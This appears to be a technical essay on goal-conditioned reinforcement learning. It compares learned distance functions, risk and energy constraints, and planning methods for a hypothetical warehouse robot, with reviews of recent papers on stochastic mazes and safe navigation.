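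Myers and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying these conditions leads to the optimal successor distance, as long as the recorded behaviour covers every state and action. Yet TMD scores only 27% to 50% on the three ant teleport datasets. With the point and stitch data, it scores 29%, well above QRL and contrastive RL but slightly below plain imitation and far below GCIVL.

One reason is probably the gap between the theorem and the training procedure. A finite log doesn't cover every action in every state, and the network meets the theorem's conditions only approximately because training balances them against the contrastive estimate. In theory, the weight on that estimate should shrink towards zero during training, but Myers and colleagues keep it constant and choose it according to how much chance and stitching they expect in each environment. The policy also has to stay close to the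 recorded actions. According to Bae and colleagues, the recorded agents in their teleport datasets, which follow OGBench's procedure, took the shortest path without regard to the black holes, so copying them pulls the policy towards the hazard.

TMD's scores also vary widely between training runs. In Bae and colleagues' tests on the ant's navigate and stitch data, their standard deviations were 12 and 13 points, against 1 or 2 for BGP. This points to unstable training, because an error in the theory would more likely lower every run's score by a similar amount.

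But even a perfect successor distance might not achieve a perfect score in these mazes. With γ = 0.99, an agent should accept a one-in-three chance of a dead end if that saves more than about 40 steps. OGBench's longest tasks take about 600 steps for the point and 1,000 for the ant, so a 40-step detour is short by comparison. Entering a black hole may therefore sometimes be optimal under the discounted objective, even though the benchmark doesn't reward speed. BGP avoids any risk of a dead end, which matches the scoring better than a sensible trade-off between speed and safety would.

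### Learning whether the agent arrives as well as when

A portal that works one time in three has the same successor distance as a guaranteed trip of 115 steps, although few users would consider them equivalent. Survival Value Learning (*SVL*; Nguimatsia Tiofack, Schramm and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such cases by learning the whole distribution of arrival times. It borrows from the statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, but here "survival" means that the agent has not yet arrived.

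The network estimates the *hazard* h(t), the probability that the agent arrives at step t if it hasn't arrived earlier. Multiplying the values of 1 − h up to step t gives S(t), the probability that the agent is still on its way after step t. When each step before arrival has a reward of −1, the value of a state is

V = −(S(0) + γS(1) + γ²S(2) + …).

For the portal, S is 1 until step 6, when the agent may arrive, and 2/3 from then on. For the walk, S is 1 until step 40 and then drops to 0. With γ = 0.99, the values are about −69 for the portal and −33 for the walk, so the walk is better. The height at which the curve of S levels off is the probability of never arriving, which cannot be recovered from the value alone.

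The hierarchical version of the method does very well on long trips. In the giant humanoid maze with navigate data, it scores 81%, while HIQL, which has the same two-level policy but learns its values differently, scores 12%. The hierarchical version has no such advantage in the teleport maze. With the ant, it scores 50% on the navigate data and 38% on the stitch data, compared with 53% and 39% for the best competing methods.

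The way the method chooses actions may explain this. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues reduce the learned distribution to a single value, V, and train the policy to copy recorded moves, giving each move a weight that grows exponentially with its gain in value. A jump that happened to land near the goal has a large gain, so it gets far more weight than the failed jumps. The policy may therefore learn to enter the black hole even if the black hole's value is correct. The researchers suggest that future work use the full distribution for risk-sensitive control.

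Learning about falls raises a more serious problem. If a recorded trip runs out of time, the method treats it as *censored*, meaning that the agent would have arrived at some unknown later time or not at all. This is valid only if the recording stopped for a reason unrelated to the agent's chance of arriving, such as a time limit. Trips that end in a fall can't be treated this way, because a fall affects that chance.

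Suppose the log contains 100 trips along the warehouse robot's route A. Four end in a fall at step 5, and the other 96 arrive at step 10. If the method treats the falls as censored, it removes those four trips from the count after step 5. All 96 remaining trips arrive at step 10, so the estimated hazard there is 1, and the estimated probability of arriving is 100% instead of 96%. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues acknowledge that catastrophic failures violate their assumption, and they leave for future work a version that would treat failure and arrival as two competing ways for a trip to end.

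## Which trade-offs between speed, energy and risk can a distance represent?

Even a method that could estimate the length, energy use and risk of every route without error would need a rule for comparing routes. Users state such rules in different ways. One user assigns a weight to energy use, another sets a limit on it, and a third wants to avoid any route with even one very bad moment.

A rule is useful to a goal-reaching agent only if it obeys the triangle inequality and is *memoryless*, meaning that the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. A goal-conditioned policy sees only the current state and the goal, so it can't follow a rule that depends on the past. The table shows which of these conditions each of eight rules meets.

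| What the user wants to keep low | Triangle inequality | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|
| Time plus λ × energy | Yes | Yes |
| Chance of never arriving | Yes, after taking a logarithm | Yes |
| Cost of the worst single step | Yes, in a stronger form | Yes |
| Time plus a price on the worst step | Yes | No |
| Time, within an energy limit | No | No |
| Time, ignoring the unluckiest 5% of outcomes | No | No |
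| Average time of the unluckiest 10% of trips | Yes | No |
| Time, with long delays weighted exponentially | Yes | Yes |

### Prices for energy and for falls

With a fixed exchange rate λ, the combined cost of time and energy adds up along a route, so each λ has its own quasimetric. The distance from dock to shelf is 10 + 30λ (route A) for λ up to 0.25, 14 + 14λ (route B) for λ between 0.25 and 3, and 20 + 12λ (route C) for larger λ. The slope of each piece is the energy that the best route uses, so the distances at two nearby exchange rates are enough to calculate the route's total energy and time. At λ = 1 the distance is 28 and at λ = 1.1 it is 29.4, so the best route uses 1.4/0.1 = 14 units of energy, and the remaining 14 are time steps.

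Falls can have a price too. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define risk as the probability of entering an error state, such as a fall or an explosion, that ends the agent's control. They show that this probability equals the expected total of a cost that is 1 when the agent enters an error state and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. With a finite penalty of K steps for a fall, as Kolobov and colleagues suggest, the user can minimise

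expected time + λ × expected energy + K × risk.

The triangle inequality still holds because the second leg adds to the total only if the robot survives the first. Ignoring energy and the few steps saved when a fall ends the trip early, the robot should take A when K is below about 133, B when K is between about 133 and 667, and C when K is higher. Unlike the discount factor, K sets how heavily risk counts without making the robot prefer a variable arrival time to a fixed one with the same mean.

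### The safest route and the worst moment

Some users don't want to trade safety for anything. Let P(s, g) be the highest probability with which any policy gets from s to g. The chances of success on two successive legs multiply, so −log P(s, g) obeys the triangle inequality for the same reason as the successor distance. From dock to shelf this distance is 0.001, and it comes from route C. (It is also what the successor distance becomes as γ approaches 1.)

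This distance is 0 between any two places joined by a risk-free path, so on a safe floor the robot could drive in circles forever without increasing its distance to the shelf. It needs a second rule, such as preferring fewer steps, to break ties.

Other users worry about one moment on the route, such as a surge of current that trips a fuse. They want the route whose worst step is least bad. *A Stronger Lower Bound on Parametric Minimum Spanning Trees* (2021) describes this as the bottleneck version of the shortest-path problem. Measured by energy per step, the worst step costs 5 on route A, 1 on B and 0.6 on C. If m(s, g) is the smallest worst step that any route achieves, then

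m(s, g) ≤ max(m(s, w), m(w, g)),

because the worst step of a two-leg trip is the worst step of one of its legs. This is stronger than the triangle inequality, which would allow the sum of the two. But a thousand-step trip at 0.6 units per step counts the same as a twenty-step one, so this rule needs a tie-breaker as well.

QRL would not learn this distance on its own, because it increases every distance until it equals a sum of step costs. An engineer could raise each step cost to a high power, learn the sum, and take the corresponding root at the end. With the tenth power, the three routes come to 5.9, 1.3 and 0.8, fairly close to their true maxima. But the step costs raised to that power would range from 0.006 to nearly 10 million, which would be hard for a network to fit.

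When the user's objective combines time with the worst step, the best route from a location can depend on how the robot got there. Suppose the user minimises time plus twice the energy of the worst step. To get from the dock to the charger, the robot has to climb a ramp in one step that uses 5 units of energy. From the charger, it can reach the shelf by a second such ramp in one step, or by a level path of four steps that use 1 unit each. A robot that starts at the charger should take the level path, for a total of 4 + 2 = 6, because the ramp would give 1 + 10 = 11. A robot that starts at the dock should climb both ramps, for a total of 2 + 10 = 12. Its worst step already uses 5 units, so taking the level path would add time without reducing the energy term, for a total of 5 + 10 = 15.

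The triangle inequality holds here, since 12 is less than 11 + 6, but the right move at the charger depends on where the robot came from. QRL would also get the distance wrong. It learns from single transitions, and each ramp costs 11 by itself, so it would estimate the distance from the dock to the shelf as 22.

### Limits

Many people would rather set a limit on energy use or risk than decide how much of either to trade for speed. A battery, for instance, holds only a certain amount of energy. Geibel and Wysotzki give the example of a chemical plant, where they think it inappropriate to treat a potentially fatal explosion as lost output. They add that with a large penalty, the user still doesn't know how much risk remains. They therefore look for the best policy whose risk stays below a threshold the user chooses.

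A limit on a trip's total energy can break the triangle inequality. Suppose a trip has two legs, and on each leg the robot can either take 5 steps and use 8 units of energy, or take 10 steps and use 4. With a limit of 10 units, the robot can complete either leg alone in 5 steps. The whole trip takes 20 steps, because one fast leg and one slow leg would together use 12 units. If a quasimetric gives each leg a distance of 5, it can't give the whole trip a distance greater than 10.

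The inequality fails because each leg, taken alone, can use the full 10 units. It holds if the legs have to share the limit. The fewest steps for the whole trip within a + b units is then at most the fewest for the first leg within a units plus the fewest for the second within b units. With 5 units for each leg, this gives 20 ≤ 10 + 10. Including the battery's charge in the state also makes the inequality hold, since a robot that hurries reaches the waypoint with 2 units left, and the goal is infinitely far from that state. Tracking a 10-unit limit to the nearest unit multiplies the number of states by 11.

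A limit on risk is harder to track than a limit on energy. A robot that has crossed the ramp safely cannot measure how much of its 1% risk allowance it has used. Its designer must decide whether it continues with what is left or gets the full 1% again because the danger has passed.

### Rules about bad luck

Users who fear rare disasters often look at the worst part of the range of outcomes. Geibel and Wysotzki describe a criterion, introduced by Heger in 1994, that minimises the worst outcome after ignoring bad outcomes whose probability is below a threshold α. Suppose each of two independent legs normally takes 10 steps but has a 4% chance of taking 100. With α = 5%, each leg counts as 10 steps. The chance of at least one delay over the whole trip is 7.8%, which is above α, so the trip counts as 110 steps. This breaks the triangle inequality, since the two legs add up to only 20 steps.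 The failure is dangerous because a trip can be cut into legs so short that each leg's risk falls below α and is ignored.

Another approach is to average over the unluckiest share of trips, known in finance as *conditional value at risk*. This measure does obey the triangle inequality, because among the unluckiest 10% of whole trips, the first legs can't be longer on average than the unluckiest 10% of all first legs, and the same is true of the second legs. But the measure isn't memoryless.

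Suppose a robot waits for a lift that usually comes at once but is 100 steps late one time in ten. After the lift, it can take a corridor of 12 steps, or a shortcut that takes 5 steps nine times in ten and 30 steps otherwise. A robot that starts its trip after the lift should take the corridor, because its unluckiest 10% of trips would average 12 steps by the corridor and 30 by the shortcut. A robot that has just waited 100 steps is already on one of its unluckiest trips, so it should now minimize its average remaining time by taking the shortcut, which averages 7.5 steps. The two robots are in the same place with the same goal, so a goal-conditioned policy would have to treat them alike.

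Geibel and Wysotzki also describe *exponential utility*, which works better. For arrival times it gives a distance of

(1/β) × log E[e^(βT)],

where T is the arrival time and a positive β makes long delays count heavily. As with the successor distance, the exponentials for two successive legs multiply, so the triangle inequality holds. A delay that the robot has already suffered multiplies the cost of every option by the same factor, so the rule is also memoryless. The successor distance, converted into steps, is in fact the same formula with β = −log(1/γ), which is why it favours gambles. Reversing the sign of β makes the goods lift that takes 1 step or 39 count as 32.6 steps instead of 7.4.

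For any positive β, however, the distance is infinite if the robot might never arrive, so all three routes to the shelf tie again unless a fall is given a finite penalty. The distance can be infinite even when the robot is sure to arrive eventually. If a move fails 10% of the time and the robot retries until it succeeds, the formula gives a finite answer only when β is below about 2.3.

Penalising variance doesn't solve the problem of falls either, because a robot that reliably falls down the stairs can have low variance. In a grid experiment, Geibel and Wysotzki found that heading for the error states as fast as possible gave no higher variance than heading for the goal as fast as possible.

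### Routes that no exchange rate selects

A penalty weight gives a well-behaved distance and a limit doesn't, so it would be convenient to translate every limit into a weight. This often works. With all three routes open, an energy limit of 20 units selects route B, and so does any weight λ between 0.25 and 3. Now suppose B closes and a new route D opens, which takes 16 steps and 24 units of energy.

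| Route | Steps | Energy | Total at λ = 1/3 | Total at λ = 5/9 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 20 | 26.7 | 40 |
| D | 16 | 24 | 24 | 29.3 | 40 |
| C | 20 | 12 | 24 | 26.7 | 32 |

Route D is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning no other route beats it on one cost without being worse on another. With an energy limit of 25 units, it is the right choice, because A uses too much energy and C is slower. But no λ gives D the lowest total, because its total is lower than C's only when λ is below 1/3 and lower than A's only when λ is above 1.

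On a chart of steps against energy, the straight line from A to C passes below D. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, describe the general rule that where the curve of best trade-offs bulges above such a line, no set of weights favours the solutions on the bulge, so a search over weights will miss them too. Geibel and Wysotzki meet a risk limit by starting with nearly all the weight on risk and increasing the weight on performance until the risk becomes too high. The same search with energy in place of risk would start at C and then jump to A, which breaks the limit. It would therefore return C, which takes 4 more steps than D.

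Minimizing a weighted sum of steps and energy can miss nearly all the Pareto-optimal trade-offs. Suppose a trip has ten legs. On the first, the robot can save 1 step by using 1 extra unit of energy. On the next it can save 2 steps for 2 units, then 4 for 4, and so on up to 512. The 1,024 combinations all have different totals, and all are Pareto-optimal. If the robot minimizes steps plus λ times energy, a user always gets the fastest combination when λ is below 1 and the one that uses the least energy when λ is above 1.

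A robot that takes A on two trips out of three and C on the third averages 13.3 steps and 24 units of energy, which is the same energy as D and 2.7 fewer steps. For a user who pays a monthly electricity bill, D is therefore a poor choice, and the weighted sum correctly excludes it. For a user whose battery holds 25 units, however, the robot would run out of energy on the two trips that use A. Whether the weighted sum misses a useful route therefore depends on whether the energy limit applies to the average or to each trip.

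Even the user with the monthly bill can't get this mixture just by choosing λ. At λ = 5/9 the totals for A and C are equal, so a policy that picks the lowest total may always take A or always take C. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes the general point that a limit on an average may require the agent to choose at random, whereas for any fixed weights some policy without randomness is optimal. The post also simulates a choice between two actions, raising the weight when the policy breaks the limit and lowering it otherwise. When the policy adapted quickly and the weight slowly, the policy kept swinging from one extreme to the other. It settled on the right mixture only when the weight adapted faster than the policy.

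*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) raises the same objection about training language models. It argues that a weighted sum lets a gain in helpfulness make up for a breach of safety or privacy, and that some requirements should override the other aims instead of being weighted against them.

### How hard is it to store every trade-off?

Finding the fastest route within an energy limit can also take far more computation than finding the route with the lowest weighted total. *On the Complexity of Combinatorial Optimization on Fixed Structures* (2024) explains that the energy-limited problem is NP-complete because it contains the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight a bag can hold. Each leg with a fast and a frugal option is like an item. The steps saved by taking the fast option are the item's value, the extra energy used is its weight,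 and the energy limit is the bag's capacity. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

Counting time in equal steps removes this difficulty. Abraham notes on his home page that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when one of the two costs is 1 per edge. For every state and every number k, a program can compute the least energy the robot needs to reach the goal in k steps, using the answers for k − 1. In a graph with n states, no useful route has more than n − 1 steps, so the table of answers has fewer than n² entries for each goal. The user then picks the smallest k whose energy is within the limit.

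The problem becomes hard again if the user wants to limit wear while minimising energy, since both vary from step to step. However, *Hardness of Minimum Barrier Shrinkage and Minimum Installation Path* (2019) notes that subset sum, a close relative of the knapsack problem, is easy when the numbers are small. Kann (2000) lists an approximation scheme for the constrained path problem that gets within any chosen percentage of the best answer in polynomial time.

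In stochastic environments, the difficulty of meeting a set of limits depends on whether the agent may choose actions at random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any deterministic policy can meet the limits. If the agent may randomise, the problem becomes a linear program, which is usually easy to solve. But the post notes that randomising is hard to justify in applications such as autonomous driving, where someone may have to explain the car's actions.

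If a single network is to cover every exchange rate, it matters how many different routes can be best as λ varies. Each of the original three routes is best for some λ. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan (2018), in *Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs*, recount that Carstensen constructed graphs in 1983 in which the number of best routes grows at least as fast as n raised to a constant multiple of log n, where n is the number of vertices. This eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. Mulmuley and Shah simplified and extended her result in 2001. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan proved that the same growth can occur in graphs without crossing edges, including grids, so restricting the problem to a flat warehouse floor does not rule it out.

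*A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (2025) says that the number can be exponential in the size of the graph, but the upper bound it cites is smaller, roughly n^(log n). For 1,024 states, n^(log n) is about 10³⁰ and 2^n is about 10³⁰⁸, both far too many to store.

Equal time steps also limit how many routes can be best as λ rises. Each new best route must use less energy than the last and take more steps. The number of steps is a whole number below n, so there can be fewer than n such routes. This bound does not apply to Carstensen's graphs, where both costs vary from edge to edge, or when a user sets separate rates for energy and wear.

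A network doesn't need every one of these routes, because the best totals at neighbouring exchange rates are nearly equal. If a route is best at some λ, its total at any rate up to 5% higher is within 5% of the best total there. About 190 exchange rates, each 5% above the last, are therefore enough to cover the range from 0.01 to 100 with at most 5% error, however large the graph. Separate rates for energy and wear would need about 36,000 combinations. The complexity results rule out an exact table of all trade-offs in the worst case, but they give no reason to doubt that one network with λ as an input could be approximately right. A finer grid of rates would still not find route D, so a user with a hard limit needs a different method.

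### Can one reward express what a user wants?

Researchers have argued more broadly about whether a single number can represent several objectives. The *reward hypothesis*, proposed by Richard Sutton, is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton wrote that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as risk-averse preferences, and they treated methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues replied that a single reward is the special case, with only one objective. They accept that a single reward is enough for some abilities, such as imitation. Their most practical argument is that an agent that keeps its objectives separate can act on one trade-off while learning about others, so it can adapt almost at once when the user's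 preferences change.

Skalse and Abate (2024) formalize the objection in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They prove that when a rule ranks policies by their expected totals on several rewards, a single reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of those totals. This rules out an energy limit, unless the limit makes no difference, and also rules out putting safety first and using speed only to break ties. They also prove that, with a fixed discount factor of at least 0.5, the standard risk-averse utilities have no equivalent reward.

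These theorems use a strict standard, under which a reward must rank every pair of policies correctly, including bad ones, without adding anything to the state. If the right policy only has to come first, the problem no longer arises, because Skalse and Abate show that every deterministic policy is optimal under some reward. An engineer could make the robot take route D by putting large penalties on the first steps of A and C, but would already have to know that D was the right route, and the penalties would be wrong if the robot got a bigger battery. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter standard by arguing that training rarely finds the best policy, so a reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly too.

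*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the most careful reply, and its examples include a taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. It proves that a single reward can represent a user's preferences exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Four of these are the standard axioms of expected utility. One of the four, *independence*, requires that mixing the same thing into two options never reverses the choice between them.

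A limit on average energy violates independence. Suppose only A and C are available, and the user wants the fastest service that averages at most 24 units per trip. If the choice is between always taking A and always taking C, the user has to choose C, because A averages 30 units. Now suppose half of all trips must follow C. If the other half follow A, the robot averages 21 units and 15 steps. If they also follow C, it averages 12 units and 20 steps. Both plans are within the limit, so the user prefers A for the other half because it takes fewer steps.

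A limit on each trip doesn't cause this reversal. A trip that drains the battery is a failure whatever happens on other trips, so a single reward can express the limit once the state includes the battery's charge. Bowling and colleagues also recommend adding information to the state for some aims that involve risk. In their example, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, which it can do only if the state records the first result.

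Risk limits are the hard case, because a probability is an average over trips. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) uses the example of an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget. Its best policy may be to forage with probability one half, and the paper counts this against the reward hypothesis. In the warehouse, the goal itself seems doubtful. With only A and C open and a limit of 1%, the robot should take the 4% risk of the ramp on about 23% of its trips, to use up the allowance that C leaves over. Few people who ask for a risk below 1% want that. Many of them probably have a rough idea of how much time or energy a lower risk is worth, and find a limit easier to state. But an operator whose insurer caps yearly accidents does mean the limit literally, and no single reward on the same states will express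 it.

Richer ways of stating goals exist, but Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 of them in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* and concluded that none is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current techniques.

A goal-reaching agent is better suited than an agent with an ordinary reward to instructions about what it *could* do, such as always being able to return to where it started. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward expresses such an instruction in every environment, because a reward depends on what happens rather than on what is possible. If a robot has learned the distance back to its dock, an engineer can forbid any move that makes this distance infinite, or longer than the user is willing to wait, without writing a new reward for each building. When outcomes are partly random, the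 distance has to reflect the probability of getting back.

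## What can a user change once the distance has been learned?

The learned distance is enough to rule out moves that leave the agent unable to return, but the user needs other information to save energy or avoid falls.

Suppose the warehouse robot comes with a time distance and a policy, both trained to minimise steps, and no one can repeat the pretraining. The user can still give the robot intermediate goals, overrule its choice of action, describe the final goal in more detail, or train it further.

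### Choosing the route with waypoints

The goal is the easiest thing to change. To send the robot along route B, the user can set the goal first to the midpoint of B and then to the shelf. The midpoint is 7 steps from the dock along B and 17 steps via route A and the shelf, so a policy that takes the fewest steps to the midpoint will follow B.

A planner can also choose waypoints by searching a graph of landmarks, as Bae and colleagues do in BGP. If each edge stores the energy or risk of that leg along with its distance, the search can take both into account. This avoids adding two optimal distances that belong to different routes, provided both numbers on an edge describe the same policy on the same short trip.

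In *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Parimi and Williams (2025) built such a graph from states that simulated agents visited in training. They trained one value function to predict the number of steps between two states and another to predict the cost of the trip. This cost measures closeness to obstacles, not the probability of failure, and rises from 0 at a set distance from an obstacle to 2 at its surface. The planner deletes every edge whose predicted distance or cost exceeds a cutoff, then finds the shortest route through the remaining edges. Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned the policy to avoid cost between waypoints.

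The table gives the average cost of a trip for one agent on the hardest problems. The indoor figures are averages over four scenes in which the agent receives only camera images.

| Policy and waypoints | Flat map | Indoor scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no waypoints | 4.0 | 14.6 |
| Original policy, shortest-route waypoints | 4.1 | 13.7 |
| Fine-tuned policy, no waypoints | 4.2 | 10.1 |
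| Fine-tuned policy, waypoints from the pruned graph | 3.1 | 8.7 |

On the flat map, only the pruned graph lowered the cost. Indoors, most of the reduction came from fine-tuning the policy, which a user with a fixed policy can't do. Feng and colleagues didn't test the pruned graph with the original policy, so we don't know how much pruning alone would have lowered the cost there.

Pruning is also a crude way to limit risk. The cutoff applies to each edge separately, so a 1% cutoff keeps a route of ten edges with a 0.9% risk each, even though the robot would fail on 8.6% of trips along it. Pruning can also be too strict, because it can disconnect goals that lie beyond a high-risk region, as *MoMo* (2026) points out.

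*Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2025) keeps the risky edges and lets the user set a budget for total risk. Its search records the risk accumulated so far along with the current landmark. It drops any partial route that exceeds the budget, and any that is no better in length or risk than another route to the same landmark. This is like adding the battery's charge to the state, except that the planner tracks the total and the policy doesn't receive it as input. If the edges measured energy instead of risk, the limit were 25 units and route B were closed, such a search would return route D, which no exchange rate selects.

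When several agents share the risk budget, the planner starts by dividing it equally. If an agent can't find a route within its share, one version of the method transfers some of the budget to it from agents that have some to spare. Another version penalizes risk, raising the penalty when the agents together exceed the budget and lowering it when they leave some unused.

Parimi and Williams tested both versions on 1,500 problems with 5 or 10 agents, at budgets ranging from the lowest achievable risk to the risk of the shortest routes. In one indoor example, the agents averaged 15 steps at the tightest budget and 10.5 at a budget a quarter of the way up that range. At the tightest budget, the transfer version's success rate fell to 74% on the flat map and 76% indoors. The pricing version succeeded more often, and both were nearly perfect with a slightly larger budget. When the planner kept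 the shares equal throughout, it never succeeded. The budget limits only the predicted risk, and Parimi and Williams acknowledge that prediction errors would distort it.

Both research groups had to train a risk estimate as well as a distance. A user can get a risk estimate without changing the policy, by recording how it performs on many short trips. Wellhausen and Hutter (2023) did this in *ArtPlanner* for a four-legged robot with a single walking controller. In simulation, they repeatedly told the robot to walk to nearby spots on random terrain while disturbing it. They then trained a network to predict the time, energy and probability of failure of any such move. Their planner deletes moves above a risk cutoff, then minimises a weighted sum of time, energy and risk over the remaining moves, with weights of 1, 0 and 5. They scaled time by the longest move in their training data, so 20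 percentage points of risk add as much to the sum as the time that move took.

On terrain from an underground robot competition, ArtPlanner's paths had a mean predicted risk of 3% per segment, against 8% for a planner without the network's estimates. The same network was used to plan and score the paths, so this comparison favours ArtPlanner. But four real robots also used ArtPlanner for 90 minutes in the competition without a planning failure or a fall. A user could change the cost weights before every trip.

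Wellhausen and Hutter ignored energy because their batteries lasted long enough and energy use correlated closely with time. This correlation is expected for a robot with one controller and one way of walking, and it limits how much energy any choice of waypoints can save.

### Waypoints don't make the robot gentler

Between waypoints, the robot still follows its learned policy. For example, the fastest motion for the mass on a frictionless track uses full force throughout, so with a maximum force of 1, the energy equals the time spent moving, which is 2 units for the direct trip.

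Suppose a user tries to slow the mass down by adding three equally spaced stops. Each quarter of the track takes 1 unit of time and 1 of energy, so the whole trip takes 4 of each, twice as much as without the stops. A gentle motion lasting the same 4 units of time would use only 0.19 units of energy.

The same problem affects route C in the warehouse, which uses little energy partly because the robot travels it slowly. A waypoint would get the robot onto route C, but the policy would then make it move faster. The trip would probably take fewer than 20 steps and use more than 12 units of energy.

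The one exception is that, because the state includes speed, a user can choose a waypoint that a gentle push would reach in exactly one time step. No action gets there sooner, so the policy pushes gently. But a planner that does this at every step has to work out every push itself, leaving the policy only to translate the desired states into motor commands.

If a controller accepts a speed command, the planner can choose speeds as well as a route. *STATE-NAV* (Yoon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated two-legged robot, using a network trained to predict how unstable the robot would be on a patch of ground at a given speed. For each patch, the planner picks the fastest speed, up to 0.5 metres per second, that keeps the predicted instability below the user's limit. It then minimises travel time at those speeds. Rough ground is slow to cross, so the robot goes round it when the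 detour is short enough. The user can change the limit without retraining anything.

Yoon and colleagues also tested which measurements predict a fall. Ranking strides by the angle between the body and the supporting foot placed a stride that led to a fall above one that didn't about 91% of the time, compared with 78% for energy use. A user who limits energy use to prevent falls is therefore relying on the weaker predictor.

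### Charging for energy at each action

Instead of changing the goal, the user can bypass the policy and choose actions with the learned distance. The rule is to pick the action that minimises

λ × energy of this step + time distance from the next state.

The step's own time is the same for every action, so the rule can leave it out. Suppose, for now, that the robot can't turn back once it has chosen a route. At the dock, the first steps score

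- λ + 9 for route A,
- λ + 13 for route B,
- 0.6λ + 19 for route C.

Route A scores better than route B by 4 at every exchange rate λ, because both first steps use the same energy. Route C scores better than A only when λ is above 25, although it has the lowest total cost whenever λ is above 3. The ramp begins after five steps and cannot be detected from the time distance, so at λ = 1 the robot takes A at a total cost of 40, although B's total cost is only 28.

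A planner can look further ahead by adding up the energy of several steps and then using the time distance to the goal from where the robot would end up. The table shows the scores at λ = 1.

| Steps ahead | Route A: energy + time left | Route B: energy + time left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 1 + 13 = 14 |
| 5 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| 6 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 6 + 8 = 14 |
| 7 | 15 + 3 = 18 | 7 + 7 = 14 |

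The routes tie at six steps, and route B scores better at seven, where route C scores 17.2. The planner avoids the ramp only once its lookahead covers two steps of it.

Seven steps are no longer enough if the robot can turn round. It could walk to the foot of the ramp, take one step back and one forward again, and score 7 + 5 = 12, which beats route B. If standing still used no energy, staying at the dock would score 10 and beat both. The time distance doesn't include the energy the robot will need later, so a plan that only delays the ramp is scored as if it avoided the energy needed to climb it. A robot that follows this rule at every step may keep delaying the ramp and never arrive.

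The penalty works better when an action's cost is immediate, as it is for the moving mass. At λ = 1, the one-step rule starts with half the maximum force, eases off as the mass speeds up, and then brakes at full force. A numerical calculation gives about 2.8 units of time and 0.78 of energy for the trip, a total cost of about 3.6. The fastest motion costs 4 and the best possible motion about 3.3, so the rule achieves roughly 60% of the possible saving. The rule requires no retraining, but it depends on how the time distance changes with small changes in speed, and a learned distance may get these slopes wrong.

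Looking further ahead requires a model that predicts the robot's position and the cost of each step. *Learned Perceptive Forward Dynamics Model for Safe and Platform-aware Robotic Navigation* (2025) trains a model to predict, from the terrain, a robot's future positions and risk of failure. Its planner scores possible paths by a weighted combination of progress towards the goal and predicted risk, and an engineer can adjust the weights without retraining. The planner can still only account for a high-cost stretch if it falls within the prediction horizon, and prediction errors tend to grow with distance. A planner that predicts all the way to the goal doesn't need the learned distance.

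### Asking for charge left in the battery

If the state includes the battery's charge, the user can include an energy budget in the goal. Suppose the robot leaves the dock with 100 units. The time distance to "at the shelf with 70 left" is 10, by route A. If the goal is to have 86 left, the distance is 14, by route B, and if it is to have 88 left, the distance is 20, by route C.

A user with a budget of 25 units wants the robot to reach the shelf with at least 75 left. The user can look up the distance to the shelf for every final charge from 75 to 100 and pick the nearest goal, which is 86 units, reached by route B in 14 steps. If the goal were exactly 75, a robot on route B would have to waste 11 units before its arrival counted. If B closes and D opens, the same lookup leads to route D, with 76 units left after 16 steps.

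A user with an exchange rate λ between energy and time can also use the same distances. At λ = 1, adding the energy used to each distance gives the true totals for all three routes. Including charge in the goal can also change how the robot moves. If the moving mass must arrive having spent no more than 0.19 units of energy, the fastest option is the gentle motion that takes 4 units of time.

So one time distance can handle every energy budget and every exchange rate, as long as the state, goals and log are set up for it before pretraining. The state and the training goals have to include the charge. Several of the maze methods compute distance from the agent's position alone, so a user can't specify a charge. The log also has to include gentle driving, or goals that require it will appear unreachable under the learned distance.

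Faulty readings could do more damage than missing ones. If the gauge sometimes jumped from 85 back to 86 when the motor stopped, QRL would learn that the robot can recharge by stopping and starting.

This approach doesn't extend to falls, because no gauge shows how much risk the robot has already taken.

### Training further on the user's reward

The user can also train the robot further with a reward that penalizes time and energy at the chosen λ. Most of the evidence on how quickly this works comes from agents that are given a reward after pretraining, as a list of numbers called a task vector.

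In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) adjusted only the task vector and kept the pretrained policy's millions of weights fixed. They tested four kinds of pretrained agent on 64 simulated tasks. One kind, HILP, builds its description of states from a symmetrical time distance. Within a few tens of episodes, performance rose by 10–40% over the agents' first attempts. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps for most bodies and 300 for a humanoid.

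LoLA, the method that improved most steadily, has to restart the agent from states it visited earlier, which is possible in a simulator but not in a warehouse. The other method, ReLA, doesn't need restarts, but its performance dropped at first on the tasks most like the warehouse, in which a point moves around a maze-like space. Retraining the whole policy caused larger drops. On the humanoid, it destroyed the agent's skills within a few updates, and the agent was slow to recover.

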